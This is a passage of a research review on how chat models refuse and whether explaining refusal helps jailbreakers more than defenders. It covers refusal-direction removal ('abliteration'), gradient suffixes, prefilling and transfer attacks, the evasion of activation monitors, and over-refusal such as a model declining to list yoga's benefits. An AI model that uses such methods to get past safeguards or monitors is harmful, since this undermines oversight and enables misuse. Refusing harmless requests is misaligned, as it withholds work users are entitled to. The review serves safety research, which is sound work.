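# Interpretability-Guided Jailbreaks: What Knowledge of Refusal Gives Attackers and Defenders

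## How chat models refuse and how jailbreaks are classified

A chat model is a large language model further trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Part of that training teaches the model to decline requests for harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon, a behaviour called refusal. A jailbreak is an input, or a change to the model itself, that makes the model comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

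People find most jailbreaks by trial and error, manual or automated, without needing a theory of why the model refuses. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations, has begun to provide one. Researchers have found signals inside chat models that track whether a request is harmful and whether the model is about to refuse it. Attackers can use such findings to make jailbreaks easier to produce or more effective, and defenders can use them to make refusal harder to bypass. To judge which side benefits more, readers need some knowledge of how refusal comes about and how researchers count a successful attack.

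### From request to reply

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each input token into a long list of numbers (its embedding) and passes these lists through a stack of layers, a few dozen of them in the models that most researchers in this area study. Activations are the numbers at any point along the way. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write x_i for the activations at token position i, and describe one layer as two additions:

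x̃_i = x_i + Attention(x_1, …, x_i)

next x_i = x̃_i + MLP(x̃_i)

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, weighting some more than others. The MLP term, a small neural network, works on one position at a time, so only attention can carry information from one token to another. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

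The model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, so chat software wraps the request in a chat template, a set of markers that open the user's turn, close it, and open the assistant's turn. Arditi and colleagues looked for the signal behind refusal in the markers after the request, because by then the model has read the whole request but has not started its reply. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. *Any-Depth Alignment*, a 2025 defence paper, reports that a probe could read the model's own assessment of harm from the tokens that open the assistant's turn, and that far less of that signal was present in the text the model generates.

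### How training produces refusal

Developers begin with a base model, which has learned only to predict text and will often answer a harmful request. They then train it with some mix of supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals, and preference optimisation, where it learns to favour replies that a person or a scoring model ranked higher. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied three such recipes to three base models, using closely matched data. Before any safety training, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 65.5% of a set of harmful requests, some of them disguised. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 34.3%, fine-tuning with written-out reasoning about safety to 6.7%, and preference optimisation to 1.2%. The recipes also made the model refuse more harmless requests that merely sound harmful, raising the refusal rate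 from 6.0% to between 34.4% and 59.6%.

The same experiments traced which layers affect refusal, and in nearly every fine-tuned model the effects began at the first layer. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem take this as a sign that the base model had already learned concepts of harm. If so, safety training attaches a behaviour to existing concepts. This is plausible, but the experiments traced only the fine-tuned models and did not look for those concepts directly in the base models.

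Much of a chat model's refusal behaviour is concentrated in the first few tokens of its reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests, and that a Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. They then made the base versions, which had no safety training, begin their replies with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful replies from the Llama base model fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model that has learned little more than to open with such a phrase will therefore look safe, because text that opens as a refusal usually continues as one. Qi and colleagues also compared the chat and base models token by token on harmful answers, using KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability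 distributions differ), and found most of the difference in the first few tokens.

Their explanation is that training seldom shows a model recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example refusals do not start with half a harmful answer and then stop. In preference training, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is never penalised for continuing one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that the later tokens of a refusal teach the model little. Under the usual training loss, the correction that a token sends back to the model's output scores is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. Once a refusal is under way, the base model predicts the rest of it well, so p is high and the correction is small. Lyu and colleagues prove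 that if p comes within ε of certainty, the gradient of the model's predictions at those positions stays below a constant times √(2ε). In their measurements on two Llama models, though, p rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off at values nearer 0.5 than 1. A token at 0.5 still sends back half the largest possible correction, so the argument explains why training strongly favours the early tokens, but not why it would neglect the late ones completely.

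Chat models' tendency to refuse can be overcome. When Qi and colleagues began the models' replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the models continued with harmful content more than half the time, compared with almost never without those tokens. A handful of fine-tuning steps on harmful examples also raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. These steps changed the model's output most at the first tokens of the reply.

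It is less certain how much of this holds for current systems. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes safety training as shallow in this sense and builds a defence on that assumption. But the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and settings and does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter. Training has also changed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes how GPT-5 learned to judge its own output instead of sorting requests into "comply" and "refuse". Its reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, while a safe partial answer can still score well. Such a model may help in general terms but withhold details, so the figures for stock openings in Llama-2 and Gemma may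 not apply to it.

A refusal in a hosted service may not come from the model. Anthropic combines trained refusal with separate classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch the conversation and block it when they detect danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 to trigger even on many requests that are probably benign. An attacker has to get past both the trained refusal and the classifiers, and knowing how refusal works inside the model helps only with the first.

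### Kinds of jailbreak and the access they need

The simplest jailbreaks are hand-written prompts. The attacker rewords the request as fiction or role-play, argues with the model, or translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. In automated black-box search, software does the rewording, with access only to the target model's inputs and outputs. In PAIR, a second language model revises the request based on the target's replies. Best-of-N sends many slightly altered copies of the request and keeps the most harmful reply.

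The third family uses gradients, which show how the model's output would shift if an input token changed. Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in 2023. It swaps tokens in an adversarial suffix, a string appended to the request, and keeps the swaps that make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. The resulting suffixes are unreadable to people. Researchers now use GCG mainly as a baseline for new methods, and later suffix attacks build on it. Finally, an attacker can change the model instead of the request, by fine-tuning it, editing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or altering its activations while it runs.

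| Family | Least access | What an explanation of refusal could add |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | Text in, text out | Hints about which framings to try |
| Automated black-box search | Text in, text out, many queries | A score for candidates, computed on a similar open model |
| Gradient-optimised suffixes | Weights of the target or of a stand-in model | A better aim, a cheaper score |
| Changes to the model | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | Where in the model to intervene |

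Some access falls between the extremes. Many interfaces let the user set how randomly the model samples tokens. In 2024, Anthropic's interface for Claude let users write the first words of the reply, a feature that Qi and colleagues warned could be exploited.

White-box jailbreaks require access to a model's weights and activations, while interpretability-guided jailbreaks use an explanation of how models refuse. GCG needs white-box access but uses no explanation of refusal. An attacker can also take an explanation from an open model and apply it to a closed one, without white-box access to the closed model.

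Attackers can use an explanation of how refusals or jailbreaks work to change what their search optimizes. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*) traced GCG's effect to the attention of the last template tokens, then changed the search to strengthen that effect. The quantity they measured can also help score candidate suffixes, because it is available before the model generates any tokens and tends to be higher for suffixes that work on more requests. An explanation can guide changes to the model's internals as well. For example, Arditi and colleagues erased from the activations a "refusal direction", along which harmful and harmless requests differ. These uses don't by themselves establish uplift, which is the advantage over the best uninformed attack at the same budget.

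### Attack success rate

Nearly every comparison of this kind uses the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge rates the attack successful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases, a classifier or a chat model with instructions. When an attack gets several attempts per request, researchers usually count the request as a success if any attempt succeeds.

Keyword matching, an early method that takes little compute, counts a jailbreak as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase. Under the rubric of StrongREJECT, a widely used benchmark, a refusal scores 0 and any other reply scores (s + c − 2)/8, where s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for specificity and convincingness. Studies commonly count a score above 0.5 as a success.

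| Replies | Keyword matching | StrongREJECT rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 4 refuse | fail | 0, fail |
| 3 only restate the request | success | s = 1, c = 1: 0, fail |
| 1 offers vague generalities | success | s = 2, c = 3: 0.375, fail |
| 2 answer in detail | success | s = 4, c = 4: 0.75, success |
| **Attack success rate** | **60%** | **20%** |

In practice, the gap between judges can be wider. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models. Translation into rare languages scored highest of the eight under keyword matching (96.0%) and lowest when a chat model graded the replies with the StrongREJECT rubric (2.7%). They read the 50 selected replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. No judge was consistently the strictest. A fine-tuned classifier gave a fiction-based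 attack a score of zero, while the rubric gave it 37.3%.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% after 90. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 100 times each. The success rate was 100% when scored by keyword matching and 50% when scored by the rubric.

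Automated judges can greatly misstate how often jailbreaks succeed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human votes on 596 replies. People confirmed 83.5% of the successes that a specialised classifier reported (its precision), and the classifier caught 97.4% of the true successes (its recall). The measured success rate equals the true rate times recall divided by precision, so this classifier overstated the rate by about 17%. The weakest of three chat-model judges had a recall of 6% and would have reported roughly a fifteenth of the true rate.

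Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reported better results for six common judges. The best, JADES, agreed with people on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of another, though the JADES team also built the first set, which may have raised its score there. The most negative audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), found that several popular judges did only slightly better than chance on the output of real attacks. Its human labellers saw only replies that one automated judge had already flagged, so the audit covered the hard cases, which are also the ones that decide an attack's score.

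In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) conclude that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it validly. They give the example of a drug trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Many jailbreak comparisons fail the first condition simply because they allow the attacks different numbers of attempts.

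### Universality and transfer

A universal jailbreak works across many different requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues measure a suffix's universality by the share of 741 harmful instructions on which it succeeds. They built each of about 1,200 suffixes against a single request, yet most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. A high attack success rate doesn't imply universality, since an attack that builds a new suffix for each request can score 100% even if no suffix works on other requests. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and minor if it unlocks only things the classifiers block as a precaution.

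A jailbreak transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one on which the attacker developed it. An outsider cannot compute gradients or read activations on a closed model, so a GCG suffix for it has to be developed on an open model and also work on the closed one. Explanations of refusal have a similar limit. Researchers outside the large companies develop them on open-weight models, so they help against a hosted service only to the extent that its model refuses in a similar way.

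## Arguments about who gains from explaining refusal

Researchers who explain how refusal works usually add a few sentences on whether the explanation will help attackers or defenders. Most conclude that defenders gain more, or that attackers gain little. Some of their arguments hold for a model that anyone can download but not for one behind an API, where users can only send text to a model on a company's servers. Others hold only as long as there are easier ways to defeat refusal.

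### Does locating refusal show how to disable it?

*Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement* (Cahyono, 2026) introduces STEER, a jailbreak that builds on the refusal direction Arditi and colleagues found. STEER uses an open model's refusal direction to decide which words of a harmful request to disguise. Cahyono concludes that any result identifying a specific, localisable safety mechanism is in principle "a blueprint for disabling it".

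Cahyono tested STEER on six open models and three sets of harmful requests, against a baseline that disguised randomly chosen words on the same budget. Averaged over the 18 combinations, STEER succeeded on 85% of requests and the baseline on 67%. STEER first has another language model reword each request, which takes no knowledge of the target's internals. Without that step, its average fell to 57%, below the baseline. Cahyono does not say whether the baseline also started from reworded requests. If it did, the 18-point gap measures what knowing the refusal direction adds; otherwise, the rewording could account for the whole gap.

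A blueprint should also be more useful the more precisely it locates the mechanism. Cahyono measures how clearly each layer separates harmful from benign prompts with the Fisher ratio:

F = (μ_H − μ_B)² / (σ_H² + σ_B²)

Here μ_H and μ_B are the average positions of harmful and benign prompts along the refusal direction, and σ_H² and σ_B² are their variances. F is large where the two groups are far apart and overlap little. Cahyono computes it from 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, and claims that models with a sharp peak at one layer are easier to attack. The published curves cover only two models, and both have a sharp peak, so there is no flat profile to compare them with. The choice of layer also made little difference to STEER, which succeeded on 83 of 100 requests to Llama-3-8B using the layer with the highest F and on 79 using the last layer.

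Cahyono expects defenders to use the same findings. They could compute the Fisher ratio before releasing a model, train it to encode refusal in several layers and directions so that no single one is critical, or teach it to refuse a wider range of phrasings. Cahyono reports measurements for the attack but tested none of these proposed defences.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), which introduces a method for tracing how a model computes its answer to one prompt, takes the opposite view. It describes the benefits of interpretability as "largely defensive" and lists modifying safety circuits in open-weight models as a possible indirect concern. Arditi and colleagues had already disabled refusal by editing weights in 2024.

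### Do defenders need the explanation more?

Yin, Han and Li (2026) write in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* that attackers can find working jailbreaks by trial and error, while defenders lack insight into why those jailbreaks work. If so, defenders need an explanation more than attackers do. Yin and colleagues add that they studied only jailbreaks that were already public.

Their data give some idea of how often trial and error works. From about 10,000 attack samples against two Llama models, they kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but complied with the jailbreak. Only 378 cases qualified for one model and 176 for the other, a rate they put at 2–3%. Repeated attempts raise the odds of success, but a provider can suspend an account that keeps trying, so trial and error is more dependable against a downloaded model than a hosted one.

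The claim that defenders need to know why jailbreaks work is harder to support. Yin and colleagues also built a detector that reads a model's activations and flags harmful requests. It uses a broad set of components that separate harmful from harmless inputs, not just the attention heads their explanation singles out. Its average score beat that of WildGuard, a classifier trained on labelled examples, on only one of seven models, so defenders could do about as well without the explanation.

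A better argument for the asymmetry is that attackers need only one input that works, while defenders have to stop all of them. Blocking each reported prompt leaves close variants open. A defender who knows what successful prompts have in common inside the model could block the whole family. But publishing this knowledge also gives it to attackers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, gives the example of a monitor that watches for certain internal features. If those features become public, attackers can look for inputs that do not activate them. They would need the model itself or a similar one to test those inputs.

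### Does a new method add risk when old ones are cheap?

In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a 2024 forum post that preceded their paper, Arditi and colleagues first defended their decision to publish a way to remove refusal from open models. They wrote that they did not see the method as introducing new risk, because anyone could already strip a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it cheaply on harmful examples. The developers of the models in the study had also released the base versions, which had no safety training to remove.

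In the paper they were slightly more guarded, acknowledging that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open-weight models. It costs less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters, and it needs neither gradient-based training nor harmful replies to train on. They still held that it did not substantially change the risks of releasing a model's weights.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether the method offered anything that fine-tuning did not. One doubted that someone who wanted to remove refusal would choose it after comparing all the available techniques. Others replied that fine-tuning can be troublesome and expensive, while this method was quick. They also pointed to the enthusiastic reception of a version for Llama 3 as a sign that the method let people do new things or do old ones faster.

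Later evidence supported the view that convenience mattered. Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who supervised the project, had expected that anyone who cared enough would fine-tune instead. In a later review under the post, he counted about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, after an adaptation of the method. He concluded that he had been wrong about demand, because the method was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning and other people had written good libraries and tutorials for it. He still thinks that jailbroken open models would have been available without the method, and that publishing it made little difference to their availability.

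The number of modified models shows how many people took up the method, not how much harm they did with it. Someone who would otherwise have downloaded a model fine-tuned to remove its refusals gains little from one modified by erasing a direction. The claim of no new risk was still too strong, because lower cost brought in more users. The weaker claim that the added risk was small may well be right for the models of 2024, but it depends on fine-tuning remaining an easy alternative. If developers made safeguards that resist fine-tuning but not the erasure of a direction, the published method would become the easiest one left.

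### Does a working jailbreak prove the explanation?

Arditi and colleagues also gave a scientific reason for publishing, which was that the jailbreak "validates our interpretability results". Nanda explained at more length in the comments that the aim was to see whether insights about a model's internals could be useful on a real task, as a check that the techniques and the understanding behind them were correct. If the explanation were wrong, an intervention based on it should fail.

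Critics in the thread replied that success at a task means little without a comparison against well-tuned alternatives. One wrote that the result did not make him less inclined to think the interpretability techniques were fake, because he did not consider the jailbreak realistically useful. Another commenter defended the general approach, arguing that interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves and that doing something hard on a real system guards against this, provided existing techniques could not have done it. The commenter added that the specific theory behind the success may still be false.

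In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a model along four distinct refusal directions produced different styles of refusal. Arditi and colleagues' original intervention still works, but its success did not establish that refusal depends on only one direction. They declined to say what their direction represents, and suggested that it might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

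If erasing a direction stops a model from refusing, then that direction affects refusal in that model. The result does not show what the direction means or whether other routes to refusal exist. An attacker can accept that uncertainty, because a jailbreak can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong, and a failed one only means trying again. If a defender protects one direction and overlooks three others, attackers can get around the defence. The test that Nanda proposed can therefore show that an explanation is good enough for attackers before it shows the same for defenders.

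### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a more general way to settle such disputes. They ask how much publishing a piece of knowledge adds to what attackers can do, and how much it adds to what defenders can do. Their paper followed a debate over OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Researchers on both sides of that debate borrowed arguments from computer security.

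Publication adds little for attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers, or for those who cannot understand or apply it. The attackers who gain most are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone." Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight mostly helps people with expertise of their own, code helps people who could not have written it, and trained weights help people who could not afford the training.

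Defenders' gains also depend on whether they would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Publication may draw more people into looking for a fix, but an effective fix has to exist and be practical to spread. Software flaws usually meet both conditions, since a vendor can often write an effective patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. He showed how to derive the key to a whole building from the key to one room, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

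They reject the common argument that a paper does no harm because someone else would soon publish the same result, or because it adds only a little to earlier work. Every researcher in a field could say this, so they think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, Arditi and colleagues could not base their case on earlier papers about fine-tuning, but they could still point to the public base models, which attackers already had. The rule is meant to stop a series of small steps, each harmless compared with the last, from adding up to a large one. It can seem too strict, since a published method is available to attackers whether or not its authors should have released it.

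Shevlane and Dafoe also advise judging a line of research by what will probably grow out of it, not by the limits of a single paper. The refusal direction is a good example. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues noted an obvious limitation of their method, that it requires access to the model's weights. Two years later, Cahyono used the same finding to develop prompts on open models and sent them unchanged to GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, where 35.5% succeeded.

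They tentatively concluded that publication harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that some AI misuse exploits human habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. That reason doesn't apply well to refusal, because a weakness in refusal is in the model, which its developer can change. Whether the change reaches the copies that attackers use depends on how the developer distributes the model.

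### Downloaded models and hosted models

For an open-weight model, most of the factors favour attackers. The Goldilocks zone is wide because the method costs little and public code automates most of it. It also takes only one capable person to edit a model and upload it for anyone to download. Nanda therefore thinks publication changed little, since one determined person would probably have produced such a model anyway. For the same reason, any finding that makes the edit easier also helps people who never read the research.

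The developer of an open-weight model can train the next version to resist a known edit, and Nanda mentions a paper from Meta on guarding against this one. But copies of the old version stay on users' machines, and the person who would have to install the fix is the one who wants to remove refusal. This makes released weights harder to fix than the master-key locks, whose owners had a reason to replace them. Publication can still improve decisions about whether to release a model. Arditi and colleagues hoped that their result would inform choices about whether to open-source more powerful models.

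When a model is available only through an API, its developer has a head start. The company's researchers can look for a refusal direction in the model, test what happens when they suppress it, and train against the weakness before outsiders know of it. Outsiders have to rely on attacks that transfer from other models. In Cahyono's transfer test, on a small model from 2024, STEER scored 35.5%, compared with 29.3% for GCG and 13.9% for the random baseline. STEER beat GCG, the better of the two uninformed attacks, by about six percentage points.

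The developer can also apply a fix for every user at once, though it is less certain that an effective fix exists. Further training makes a jailbreak less likely to work but doesn't remove the flaw as a software patch would. Developers can instead monitor activations, and the detector built by Yin and colleagues needs only a single pass through the model. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that attackers can train against a detector if they have access to it. They cite the text generator Grover, whose remaining output became harder to detect once its developers had filtered out what their detector caught. A company therefore has a reason to publish how refusal works in general but keep the details of its own monitor private, although this would make it harder for outside researchers to check that the monitor works.

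### What the evidence should show

These arguments lead to different expectations about experiments and real attacks. Several concern adaptive attacks, which an attacker redesigns using knowledge of the defence being tested. Testing a defence only against older jailbreaks gives little evidence about who gains, because the attackers have not yet used what the defenders published.

| Evidence | If attackers gain more | If defenders gain more |
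|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of attack search | Searches guided by an explanation clearly beat the best unguided search at the same budget, on several models | The lead is small, or disappears when both searches share the steps that need no internal knowledge |
| Defences built on an explanation | They stop known jailbreaks but fail against adaptive attacks | They withstand adaptive attacks, beat defences built without the explanation, and do not refuse more harmless requests |
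| New open-weight models | Removing refusal stays as cheap as it was in 2024 | The cost rises from one generation to the next |
| Hosted models | Jailbreaks derived from open models' internals work well on them | Successful jailbreaks still come from hand-written prompts and black-box search, and developers catch more of them by reading activations |

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors suggest that attackers gain more where people can download the weights and defenders gain more where a company keeps them private. An open-weight model whose refusals remain hard to remove after attackers have studied the defence would count against this, as would a guided attack that beats unguided ones by a wide margin on current hosted models. Explanations of refusal may also matter little to either side, in which case attacks and defences that use them would do no better than equally well-funded ones that do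 not.

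## Experiments that alter a model's internals to locate refusal

A probe can show that a model's activations carry information about harm, but the model may not use that information when it refuses. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model runs and record whether it still refuses. Most of these experiments start from a refusal direction, which researchers compute by subtracting one average activation from another.

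### The difference-in-means direction

Let H be a set of harmful requests and S a set of harmless ones. Researchers run the model on every request t and record its activations x(t) at one layer and one token position. They average each set and take the difference:

μ = (1/|H|) × the sum of x(t) over all t in H

ν = (1/|S|) × the sum of x(t) over all t in S

r = μ − ν

The vector r points from the average harmless request to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1. The dot product r̂ · x, called the projection of x onto this direction, measures how far along it the request x lies.

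Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the harmful mean is (3, 1) and the harmless mean is (1, 1). Then r = (2, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0). A new request with activations (2.5, 4) has a projection of 1 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 2.5. The harmless mean projects to 1 and the harmful mean to 3, so the new request is three quarters of the way towards the harmful side. Its second number is far from both means but does not affect the projection, because both means have the same second number.

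The subtraction picks up every average difference between the two sets. If all the harmful requests concerned computers and all the harmless ones cooking, r would partly encode the topic. A chat model also refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, so the formula alone does not establish whether r represents harm or refusal.

### Why removal and addition are separate tests

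Removing a direction means subtracting an activation's projection onto it, which turns (2.5, 4) into (0, 4). If the model then answers requests it used to refuse, the direction was necessary for those refusals. Adding a direction means adding r to the activations of a harmless request, which moves the harmless mean from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the harmful mean. If the model then refuses the request, the direction was sufficient for refusal, given everything else the model computes.

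A direction can pass the test for sufficiency and fail the test for necessity, or the reverse. If a model refuses whenever either of two signals is high, adding one signal triggers a refusal, but removing one doesn't prevent refusal when the other is still high. If the model refuses only when both signals are high, removing either one prevents refusal, but adding one to a harmless request doesn't trigger it.

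### Thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed each model's direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They tested removal on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark whose ten categories include malware, fraud and physical harm, and addition on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks. These sets did not overlap, so a direction could not succeed by fitting the instructions used to compute it.

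Each unaltered model also answered the same instructions as a baseline. Arditi and colleagues scored the replies to harmful instructions by keyword matching and with a classifier that labeled the content as safe or unsafe.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions. After removal, refusal rates fell across the 13 models and the replies became unsafe. Addition made the models refuse even harmless instructions. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. With 100 instructions per test, the standard error is at most five percentage points, which is small compared with these changes.

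Arditi and colleagues also tested removal on 159 harmful requests from a second benchmark, HarmBench, with each model's default system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation). For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the attack success rate after removal was 4.4% with the system prompt and 62.9% without it. The Qwen models had success rates between 78% and 84% with their own system prompts. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety rules, but giving the same prompt to two Qwen models lowered their rates by only four to six points, so the Llama 2 models apparently respond more strongly to system instructions in general. Removing the direction left most of the Llama 2 models' refusals intact when the system prompt was present, which weakens the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal.

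The alteration had little effect on other abilities. When Arditi and colleagues tested general knowledge, science, school mathematics and common-sense reasoning, the altered models scored less than one percentage point below the originals on average, and most differences were within the noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose mathematics score fell from 48.1% to 41.8%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which safety-trained models tend to object to. When a question assumed that governments hide alien spacecraft, the original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, while the altered version gave reasons for the secrecy.

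Arditi and colleagues described their result as more an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find the direction. They showed that a single direction with these effects exists in each model. Later work would have to determine whether other directions have the same effects.

### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of averages. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. The directions they found had fewer side effects than the difference in means, reducing the loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA by 40% on average across seven models.

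They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has these properties. Such a region takes the form of a cone:

cone = all sums λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

Here the b vectors are at right angles to one another and form the edges of the cone. With two edges, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is every direction that points up, right or somewhere between. Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from each cone and tested how well removing each one worked. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions failed. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did, perhaps because their activations contain more numbers (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter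 model).

A five-dimensional cone need not contain five separate mechanisms. Two directions at right angles do not interfere with each other at the layer where a researcher removes one, but later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means and removed it, and the model's later activations then pointed less along the difference in means as well. The reverse also held. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are independent in this sense if, at every layer,

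cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ removed, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ removed, μ)

where cos is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). Removing one direction must leave the model's expression of the other unchanged throughout the network.

Several refusal directions passed this test in each model, and removing any of them produced more compliance than removing a random vector. Each additional direction was less effective than the one before. In a small Gemma model, removing several at once worked better than removing one, and removing enough of them had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement, which suggests that the independent directions affect different parts of the refusal process.

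This is good evidence against a single mechanism, but the search method limits what it shows about how the model normally works. A gradient search looks for any direction that produces the required outputs, and in a space of thousands of dimensions it may find directions that the model rarely or never uses on its own. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

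### Refusals of different kinds

Researchers usually study refusal with harmful requests, but models also decline questions that are incomplete, ask for something the model cannot do, or assume that it has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each category, it computes the difference in mean activations between prompts that call for refusal and benign prompts. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between these vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were nearly orthogonal. Safety refusals clustered together, apart from refusals due to missing information or abilities.

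Adding these directions nevertheless had almost the same effect on behaviour. Half of the 200 test prompts called for refusal, and the unaltered models handled exactly half of each kind correctly. Adding nearly any of the directions at full strength made the models refuse almost everything, harmful or not. Accuracy stayed near 50% because each additional correct refusal came with an additional mistaken one. The wording of the refusals changed with the direction, from legal disclaimers to short expressions of confusion.

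Removal gave different results. The table shows the share of previously refused prompts that each model stopped refusing, in a pool drawn from all the categories.

| Model | Median of the 11 single directions | Best single direction | One direction from all categories mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 6.5% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3% | 14.1% | 81.1% |

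Most single directions were thus nearly sufficient for refusal but far from necessary, as in the imaginary model with two signals. *There Is More to Refusal* also reports that removing the general safety direction collapsed refusals on safety-related prompts but left 30% to 50% of other kinds of refusals in place. This result is hard to reconcile with the pooled figures for the same direction, 1.8% to 14.1%, unless the pool contained few safety-related prompts.

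The success of the mixed direction suggests that the categories have something in common. The study looked for it using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It found a small core of features that appeared across the categories, and many others that appeared in only one or a few and tracked a particular style or subject. On this account, each refusal direction combines the same core with different, more specialised features, so adding any of these directions increases the activation of the core features.

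### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represented harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by comparing two token positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template after it, in two Llama models and one Qwen model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Leaving out the template tokens after the request lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%, and the other two models' rates by about 15 to 17 percentage points. The decision to refuse seems to form partly while the model processes those last template tokens.

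The next step was to look at the model's mistakes, because harm and refusal come apart there. A model sometimes answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. For the activations h of each such request, Zhao and colleagues computed

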